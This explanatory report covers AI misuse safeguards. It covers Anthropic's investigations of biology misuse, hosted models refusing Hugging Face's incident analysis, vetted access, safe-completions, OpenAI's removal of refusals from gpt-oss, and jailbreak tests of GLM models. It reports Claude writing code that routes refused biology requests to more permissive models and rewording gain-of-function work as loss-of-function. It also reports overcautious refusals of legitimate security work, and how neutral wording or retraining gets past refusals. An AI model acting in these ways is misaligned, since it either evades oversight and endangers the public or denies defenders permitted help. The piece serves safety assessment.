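The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research might have led to better vaccines, but could also have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned for a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had also arranged for a competitor's model to receive the requests that Claude would refuse.

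Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology requests to more permissive models, after the developer presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit documents from the virus project, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

In the second case, the classifiers limited the help a researcher got from Claude but didn't prevent it. The researcher, who was planning experiments on bird flu, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher could use only two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these two models had given mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

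The classifiers intervened much less in the other three cases. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two researchers worked on toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so it let most of this work through. One of these researchers told Claude to be vague in progress reports about what the substances were.

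| Case | What the classifiers did | What Anthropic learned by looking further |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Virus grant application | Blocked the original requests | Military institute; hidden platform serving dozens of scientists |
| 2. Bird flu experiments | Kept the researcher on weak models | Weeks of planning, through disguised access |
| 3. Second virus grant application | Did not block it | A reseller with more than a dozen customers, linked to banned accounts |
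| 4 and 5. Toxins | Let most of the work through | State-supported research programmes |

The classifiers blocked the most plainly dangerous work, and in the first case they also alerted Anthropic to it. Investigators then found evidence that no classifier could have detected from a single request, such as who ran an account and how they had disguised their location. They needed Anthropic's records to do this. To hide its requests, the platform in the first case had sent them through a service that kept no data.

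The refusals trained into Claude seem to have contributed least to the blocking, which Anthropic credits to its classifiers. The models that helped users had refusal training too. The refusals may have discouraged cruder attempts, which Anthropic left out because it chose cases that were notable or new.

Even after investigating, Anthropic didn't know what the scientists intended. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told the New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). But Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", though nothing Anthropic published establishes this.

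Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for getting around its regional restrictions, a rule it could enforce without knowing their purpose. It is therefore impossible to say whether the bans stopped misusers or wronged honest scientists. Blocking everyone at a suspect institution would mean refusing many legitimate requests. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

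### The break-in at Hugging Face

Models can also refuse legitimate requests. In July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. This meant sending the models real attack commands and malicious code. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that hosted models blocked the requests because their guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

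Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that refuses openly malicious requests but not exploit tasks. With AI's help, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so it also didn't have to send the attacker's data or any exposed credentials to another company.

Hugging Face later named the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). By contrast, Campbell and colleagues had found no refusals for log analysis in the student competition. The difference may be that Hugging Face's log contained the attack itself. Safeguards that look for malicious material will find a lot of it in a recently attacked company's files.

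OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, for the test, it had reduced the attacking models' cyber refusals and switched off the classifiers it normally uses. Hugging Face therefore faced AI models with weakened safeguards, while the first models it tried for its defence had their safeguards on.

People who already disliked such safeguards took this as proof. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is built around open models, said they let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's own disclosure was more measured and described the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

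The incident is good evidence that a model can wrongly refuse a request when help is urgently needed. It is weaker evidence about refusals that come from a model's training, because Hugging Face didn't report how much of the blocking came from training and how much from classifiers. It also didn't report how much time it lost before switching models. A company with less expertise or hardware might have had no good model to switch to.

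Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Coursera, made a similar complaint in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check its own AI agent, OpenWorker, for security flaws. Neither would finish the review. One stopped early, and the other tried to switch to a weaker model. The team then completed the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code.

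But OpenWorker is open source, so anyone can download its code and send the same request. A model couldn't tell a hacker searching for a way into OpenWorker from a member of Ng's team. This only partly justifies the refusals, because the hacker could also use GLM-5.2. Anthropic seems to have accepted some of the criticism, since Fable 5.1 allows such searches.

Ng is a prominent advocate of open models and had released OpenWorker only a week before making the complaint. Ng still accepts, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, that models should refuse to help with clearly criminal acts, but would put more effort into making sure people use AI responsibly than into making the models safe.

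### Checking the person instead of the request

Vetting users gives the developer information that the request doesn't contain. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only to security researchers it has approved. In the test described earlier, it answered 95% of advanced requests, compared with 1.5% for ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3%, and that researchers had complained about its refusals.

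Approved researchers can do useful work with such a model. OpenAI used one to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google. OpenAI controls access by verifying identities, monitoring use and requiring legal statements about the intended work. From September 2026 it also required individual users to log in with a physical security key.

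The 95% figure shows that GPT-5.6-Cyber rarely refuses, so nearly all the protection has to come from the vetting. Suppose, with invented shares, that OpenAI approves 80% of legitimate researchers and 5% of misusers, and that everyone else uses ordinary Sol. If all of them send requests like those in OpenAI's test, the results are:

| Policy | Legitimate requests answered | Misusers' requests answered |
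|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Sol for everyone | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users only | 76.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber for everyone | 95% | 95% |

If the model can't tell the two groups apart, any change to its refusals would affect both equally, so no such change could produce the middle row. But even with vetting, misusers as a group get about four times as many answers as they would from ordinary Sol. Vetting is worthwhile if the benefit to defenders outweighs that increase, which depends heavily on how many misusers are approved. If OpenAI approved 20% of them instead of 5%, the model would answer about 20% of misusers' requests.

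Vetting also takes time, so a company that wants to benefit in an emergency has to apply beforehand. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for cyber defenders only after the attack, when Hugging Face had already begun its analysis with an open-weight model.

Approved users don't always get the help they were promised. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), verified security researchers complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Thompson, who runs the company RemoteThreat, thinks such policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models.

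In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on access to stronger ones. It now invites life scientists to apply to an access programme, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI offers organisations a similar programme through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and asks them to describe their planned work. A scientist who works alone may find it hard to qualify.

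Even careful vetting can only establish who people are and where they work, which doesn't show what they will do. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases might have been able to prove that they were scientists, but a developer would still have had to decide whether to trust their institutions and governments, which is partly a political judgement. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that trusted user programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. It wants developers to check accounts and institutions, and to keep enough records to notice misuse later.

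### Answering part of a request

A developer can also make a model's responses depend less on guesses about the user's purpose and more on how much harm an answer would make possible. OpenAI took this approach with safe-completions, which it introduced with GPT-5 in 2025. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a person who asks about the tactics of car thieves can get a broad overview of well-known methods, but not instructions. A stated purpose can still count against the user, because the model should refuse anyone who announces a plan to do harm.

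Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training two otherwise similar models, one to comply or refuse and the other to give safe-completions. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to questions about illicit behaviour and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30%. The safe-completion model was therefore more useful without being less safe, which changing a cut-off can't usually achieve.

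Partial answers may also make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risk, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of those from o3, which OpenAI had trained to either comply or refuse. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so safe-completions may explain only part of the difference.

This approach works best when an answer can leave out the dangerous part and still be useful. A student may learn a lot from a general explanation, but Hugging Face needed a model to read specific malicious code, and general advice about break-ins would hardly have helped. Security researchers often have the same problem. According to InternetUA, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce the attack.

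Linder and colleagues propose a more detailed way to judge content in cybersecurity. They would ignore the stated purpose and rate five things: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how harmful the attack could be, how much expertise the answer requires, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such help. A developer using this method would give the same answer to the two requests that differed only in their opening remarks.

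Hugging Face might still have done badly under this method, because few legitimate users send a model thousands of real attack commands. Rating each request separately can also miss a harmful project that has been divided into acceptable parts. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and also want developers to monitor users across many requests.

### What data on both errors would settle

Developers publish how often their models refuse harmful requests more readily than how often they refuse legitimate ones. Campbell and colleagues want evaluators to measure both, as SecureBio already does in biology. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes 542 prompts that experts sorted by risk. The highest tier covers a few topics that SecureBio would restrict, the middle tier covers research that it would open to verified scientists, and the lowest covers biology that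 should be available to everyone.

SecureBio repeats the test because a model's refusals can change after release. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. If the model still refused as many hazardous prompts as before, its safeguards had become better at telling the two kinds apart, but if it refused fewer, Anthropic may just have loosened the safeguards. An assessor needs the scores for both kinds of prompt to tell which happened.

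A test like this sorts requests by subject, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes between two people who ask for the same thing. For that, testers need requests whose purpose they already know. They could hire one team to attack a practice network and another to defend it, and give both teams the same model for several days. They would count how many complete projects the safeguards stopped on each side, since a count of single requests would miss projects that the attackers split across several requests.

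Developers could also publish more about vetted access, including how many legitimate applicants they turn away and how many approved users they later ban. They could have testers apply under false pretences to estimate how many misusers get approved. If almost no misusers were approved, developers would have a strong reason to keep strict refusals for the general public, because defenders could use vetted access instead.

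If the safeguards stopped 60% of the attackers' projects and only 5% of the defenders', that would be good evidence that they can distinguish misuse from legitimate work, at least in cybersecurity. If the defenders' figure were 55% instead, the safeguards would merely be restricting a subject. They would reduce misuse just as much for now, but an assessor should be slower to count on that reduction in a long-term estimate, because developers face pressure to relax restrictions that block so much legitimate work.

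## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss with its refusals trained away

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who downloaded them could train away their refusals, so OpenAI did not count refusals as a safeguard when it estimated the worst that misusers might do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI altered copies of the larger model to make them as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI justified the release on the grounds that even the altered copies fell short of the High level in its Preparedness Framework and added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models.

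### Removing refusals and adding skill

Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated misuse risk by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss looked safe by that measure. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model responded safely to about 98% to 99% of harmful requests, even when testers added known jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues then trained a copy further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Afterwards it refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities.

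The copy of gpt-oss with its refusals trained away was a helpful-only variant, which has only the original model's skills. In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer also tries to add new ones. OpenAI imagined a misuser with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. It imitated this person by training one copy for biology, on expert material and on searching the web, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. OpenAI did not release the biology or cybersecurity copy.

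In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing, with less from the extra training. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused a test task, and the altered copy's small gain was within the margin of error.

Of OpenAI's four main biology tests, only the one with long written answers about creating biological threats drew many refusals. The released model scored zero on it because it wouldn't answer. Human experts score about 20%, and the altered copy did better than they did. On the other tests, counting refusals would have made little difference.

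### How the altered copies compared

OpenAI compared the biology copy with a helpful-only version of its hosted model o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It compared the cybersecurity copy only with o3.

| Test | Expert score | Altered copy against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
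| Long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | About equal to all three |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | – | – | 3 points below | Not compared |
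| Practice networks, without hints | – | – | Both 0% | Not compared |

SecureBio ran four further biology tests, on which the altered copy did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. "Below o3" is a fair summary of OpenAI's own biology tests, but the margin was small.

The cybersecurity result was clearer because neither model could break into any of the five practice networks unaided. The altered copy failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. These problems were unrelated to hacking, so further training on hacking puzzles would probably not have fixed them.

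A misuser can also let a model try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with this formula:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If p is 10% and the attempts are fully independent (α = 1), 100 attempts almost guarantee a success. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, the chance is only 65% (1 − 0.9^10). From its test results, OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably attract attention.

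### Whether a misuser could do better

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered copies did not reach High in either field. Its argument about absolute risk was that the copies were no more dangerous than o3, which was itself below High. That argument depends on OpenAI having drawn out nearly as much dangerous capability as a skilled misuser could.

There are good reasons to think it came close. OpenAI used the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, which few misusers could match. OpenAI also tried other methods. In cybersecurity, training on a stronger model's solutions and having gpt-oss choose among several next steps each raised scores by at most four points. In biology, taking the most common of many answers didn't help.

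But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. They had little training data, and none of it covered previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by having a model divide work among several copies of itself. A misuser might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had left out when it first trained gpt-oss.

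It is unclear how much knowledge gpt-oss was missing. OpenAI had filtered out some dangerous material and roughly halved the text in several biology datasets. To test whether halving the text had worked, it removed the refusals from o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained on the full amount. The two models did about equally well on biology questions. Halving the text seems to have offered little protection, but the result also suggests that someone misusing the model wouldn't gain much by restoring it.

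OpenAI's test also assumed that the misuser would work alone. A biology company might spend far more on retraining gpt-oss for legitimate research and then publish the more capable model, which misusers could use for free. The test did not cover this case, and it could not cover methods invented later, which people will still be able to apply to the released weights.

In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said that OpenAI had done a reasonable job for a low or moderate amount of effort, but that its tests did not rule out High capability in biology. Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss had met that threshold, and a 35% chance that o3 had. If o3 was already High, showing that gpt-oss was slightly weaker would not establish that gpt-oss was safe to release.

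Greenblatt also made a rough guess that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but tentatively supported it, expecting it to save more lives in the long run and to help safety researchers. A reader replied that gpt-oss did much worse on private tests than on well-known ones and posed almost no risk, which Greenblatt thought plausible. Another, with laboratory experience, pointed out that written tests can't measure manual skill. The true risk might therefore have been well below what the scores suggested, but the estimates differ so much that the "below High" rating rested more on judgement than on measurement.

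### What METR could check

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR published an account of its review in October 2025.

METR made 17 recommendations about how to run the test on gpt-oss, based on an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and records from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days. METR did not repeat the experiment, and its review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights.

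METR marked six of its recommendations as urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five. OpenAI corrected the test on published laboratory procedures, which had overstated models' scores in an earlier version, and trained the biology copy on more material of that kind. It showed how some scores changed with more computing effort and described the resources it assumed a misuser would have. It also reported results for a copy with only its refusals removed, so that readers could tell whether a model was unwilling or unable to answer. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table shows eight.

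OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't tell which comparison with experts counts. On the multiple-choice laboratory test, for example, every model OpenAI tested beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% scored by the experts' most common answers.

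The rating of o3 is hard to check for the same reason. METR noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert standard on three of four biology tests, missing it only on the 108-question test of published procedures. Later, o3 also fell short on the test of unpublished procedures. If those two tests kept o3 below High, OpenAI should explain why they outweighed the others.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions. But at OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper that covered how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. METR's review is a good reason to trust that OpenAI improved its experiment, but it can't establish whether the altered copies were below the threshold, because METR never saw that threshold.

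### Risk that rises in small steps

OpenAI made the marginal argument for biology, the field in which gpt-oss was most capable: the model gave misusers little they couldn't already get elsewhere. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss because OpenAI hadn't put the other models through adversarial fine-tuning. It therefore underestimated what a misuser could get from them and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But gpt-oss was clearly better than all three at finding errors in unpublished procedures, even before OpenAI altered it. The larger gpt-oss model also fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so a misuser might find it more convenient and cheaper to run than a bigger model with similar scores.

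The result also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. When SecureBio did its tests, the strongest open-weight rival was DeepSeek R1, and the altered gpt-oss was generally ahead of it. Other developers then released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which OpenAI found matched the altered gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss then seemed to add less to what open-weight models could already do, although the model was just as dangerous as before.

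This reasoning is sound for a single release, but risk can build up when many developers use it in turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 60 marks the High threshold and the best open-weight model scores 45. If each developer may release a model up to three points better than the best one available, the fifth release can reach 60, a level that would have been unacceptable in one jump. A three-point increase may also be too small to detect, since Wallace and colleagues report uncertainties of several points on some tests.

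Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases could reach High or even Critical "without any clear step change improvements", and want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Greenblatt thinks absolute risk matters more if developers are to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI used arguments about both in 2025. But when Wallace and colleagues presented *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, their abstract emphasised marginal risk, concluding that the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

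One remedy would be to measure every release against a fixed starting point. In the example, if developers measured from the original 45 and allowed a total rise of six points, the third release, at 54, would fail. Its developer could fairly object that people can already download a model scoring 51, so blocking the new one prevents only three points of added ability. Less careful developers might release equivalent models anyway. A fixed limit therefore works only if most leading developers accept it or governments impose it.

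The marginal argument also doesn't account for misusers combining models. Someone could use a stronger hosted model for the harmless-looking parts of a project and an altered open-weight model for the parts the hosted one refuses. An outside reviewer asked OpenAI to estimate this effect by combining scores from hosted and open-weight models and counting refusals as zero. OpenAI declined because hosted models seldom refused its test questions, most of which were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. That was a reasonable objection to the calculation, but misusers could still combine models this way. As hosted models get better at refusing, an open-weight model that will do what they refuse may become more useful to a misuser, even if its own abilities stay the same.

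### The argument after o3

By July 2026, o3 was a poor standard for judging a new model. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the largest model a score of about 54% on a virology test where human experts average 22%. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity two months later. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are also far stronger than o3.

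None of this makes OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss wrong, and the model adds even less risk now that people can download better ones. But another developer would struggle to reuse the absolute argument. An open-weight model that stayed below o3 even after adversarial fine-tuning would be too weak to compete with current open-weight models. If it scored above o3, the comparison wouldn't show whether it reached the High threshold, so the developer would have to test for that directly.

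If the altered copy did reach High, refusals couldn't serve as the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires, because OpenAI showed with gpt-oss that retraining can remove them almost completely. The developer would need protections that survive retraining, or would have to keep the weights private. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High, and that safe releases would then require new ways to keep people from retraining models for harmful tasks, along with stronger defences in society.

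The marginal argument, by contrast, becomes easier to make as open-weight models improve. Once someone had released a High model, another developer could describe releasing its own as a small step. Developers who kept this part of OpenAI's case and dropped the absolute part would be relying on the argument that sets no upper limit on risk.

It is unclear whether any developer put a new open-weight model through the full test in 2026. OpenAI had earlier released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying content. It made them by fine-tuning gpt-oss, so the original estimate should still roughly apply. OpenAI also gave SecureBio a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without learned refusals, but Sol is a hosted model, and OpenAI did not necessarily try to train dangerous skills into it. Outside researchers can run the full test on any open-weight model, but few have $1 million for computing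 or access to training software and expert data like OpenAI's.

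## Whether refusal training protects anything once the weights are public

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it gave the model's refusals no credit against a well-funded misuser, who could train them away. Most people who misuse AI are not well funded, and many may never try to alter a model. One reasonable view is that refusals in an open-weight model are worth nothing, because a single person can remove them and share the result. Another is that they still have some value, because they turn away casual misusers, apply to every unaltered copy that a hosting company runs, and take some effort to remove. The best recent evidence, from tests of the Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, favours the first view for serious attacks but leaves refusals a modest role in preventing everyday misuse.

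### One removal, many copies

Once somebody has removed the refusals from an open-weight model, everyone else only has to download the stripped copy, which works for as long as anyone keeps the file. If removing the refusals costs $10,000 and 5,000 people use the copy, the cost is $2 per user.

If enough people can strip the refusals from a model, someone is almost certain to publish the result. Suppose 1,000 people could do it and each has an independent 1% chance of publishing. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. With only 100 such people, there is still a 63% chance that at least one publishes a copy. A developer can make removal harder, but this won't help much unless very few people can still do it.

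People publish copies of open-weight models with the refusal training removed. In November 2026 Transformer counted more than 6,500 of them on Hugging Face. The count doesn't show how many people use them, and many may be variations on the same few originals or too weak to be dangerous. But one good copy of each capable model is enough for the argument that refusal training protects nothing once the weights are public.

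Older models whose refusals have been removed also limit what a new model's refusals can achieve. If people can already download one that completes 60% of some set of harmful tasks, and a new model can complete 65%, the new model's refusals protect against only the extra five percentage points, and only until someone removes those refusals too.

### People who use the model as it comes

One argument for giving refusals some credit is that some people can't remove a model's refusal training themselves and don't look for a copy that somebody else has modified. Someone who asks an ordinary copy for help harassing a former partner, and is refused, may not know that other versions exist, or may calm down before finding one.

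Running the best open-weight models also takes a lot of hardware. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which fill 753 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A high-end data-centre processor such as Nvidia's H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a user would need at least six. Most people will therefore use a copy that a company runs for them. If the company runs the weights unchanged, the refusals still apply, and the company can add classifiers and ban accounts as the developer of a hosted model would.

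The hardware barrier would stop a bored teenager more reliably than a criminal gang. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, renting an eight-processor server for 50 hours costs $1,200. The barrier may also shrink. Z.ai has already released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has fewer than half as many parameters. Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare, wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

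Refusals can also deter attackers, but much less effectively when the model's weights are open because, as Saxe pointed out, an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no records with the developer. Refusals can still annoy that attacker, but they don't create a risk of getting caught. A hosting company that keeps logs restores some of that risk, though only for people who choose to use it.

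Both answers can be right because they concern different people. The invented figures below describe 1,000 would-be misusers of an open-weight model.

| Misusers | Number | Damage each would do | Give up when the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 700 | $500 | Yes |
| Persistent | 290 | $500 | No |
| Serious attackers | 10 | $1 million | No |

Refusals stop 70% of these people but prevent only about 3% of the damage ($350,000 out of $10.5 million). Without the ten serious attackers, refusals would prevent about 71% of the remaining damage. An assessor might therefore give an open-weight model's refusals substantial credit when estimating the risk of petty fraud or harassment, but almost none for attacks on hospitals or power grids. The capability thresholds in company frameworks are mostly about the second kind of harm.

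### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing it three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI ran the model on its own servers without adding classifiers or other protections, as someone who downloaded it might.

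CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because a neutral request would have been ambiguous. The model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used whichever worked best, but GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. When it did answer, the jailbreak often made the answer less detailed.

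CAISI got a very different result when it gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that each required building an exploit for a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model had up to 300 turns per task and never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards did not fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. But a model that refuses most such tasks would almost certainly have refused at least one.

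GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct.

The comparison with US models also reflects more than refusal training. CAISI tested those models as the public uses them, with any classifiers their developers had switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards Z.ai had trained into its weights. This is a fair way to compare what a misuser could get from each model. But it can't show whether Z.ai's refusal training was less thorough than the American companies', because classifiers may account for much of the difference.

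CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and didn't test copies with their safeguards removed. It also didn't test Z.ai's own hosted service, which may have had further protections. CAISI (2026) warned in its summary of the assessment that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

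Even before anyone removes GLM-5.2's refusal training, its refusals depend heavily on users saying they mean harm. They might stop someone careless or naive, but a hacker can avoid them by describing the work as an ordinary technical task.

### Why SaferAI saw no refusals

The nonprofit SaferAI also assessed GLM-5.2 and reported no refusals at all. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when asked for exploits without a stated malicious purpose. SaferAI's result is therefore expected if it worded its tasks neutrally, as testers measuring ability usually do.

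The difference in wording is the most likely explanation, but testers can also differ in how they run a model and what they count as a refusal. CAISI counted an answer to a malicious request as compliant only if it complied fully. Another tester might also count partial answers as compliant and so record fewer refusals.

Someone could easily check this explanation by resending CAISI's 30 requests to GLM-5.2 without the statements of bad intent. If the model answered nearly all of them, the wording would explain why CAISI's and SaferAI's results differ. If it still refused most, the subject of the request would matter more than the stated purpose, and SaferAI's result would need another explanation.

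Until someone does this, neither result is a good summary of the model. An assessor who read only SaferAI's report might think Z.ai had never trained GLM-5.2 to refuse, and one who saw only the results of the 30 malicious requests might think the model was well protected against hackers.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai took more care over GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it announced the model on August 14, 2026, but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, it gave access to selected partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

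GLM-5.3's hacking ability gave Z.ai reason to be careful. On ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits from which CAISI had drawn its ten tasks, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%.

Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests, set up monitoring of the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training goes with the weights when someone downloads them. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. That limit seems unenforceable once the weights are public, unless the public version lacks those abilities, and later tests found that the public version could build working exploits.

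Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The Batch contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The two-week delay may still have helped a little, because partners could look for flaws in important software before attackers had the same model. But security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Even a maintainer who heard about a flaw on the first day might not have had time to repair it and get the repair installed on customers' computers before the weights came out.

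### Attacks with GLM-5.3

On September 17, CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). GLM-5.3 built 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview built 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be chance. Less than five months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, anyone could download a model about as good at this task.

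In simulated tests, Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but add that it can also help defenders.

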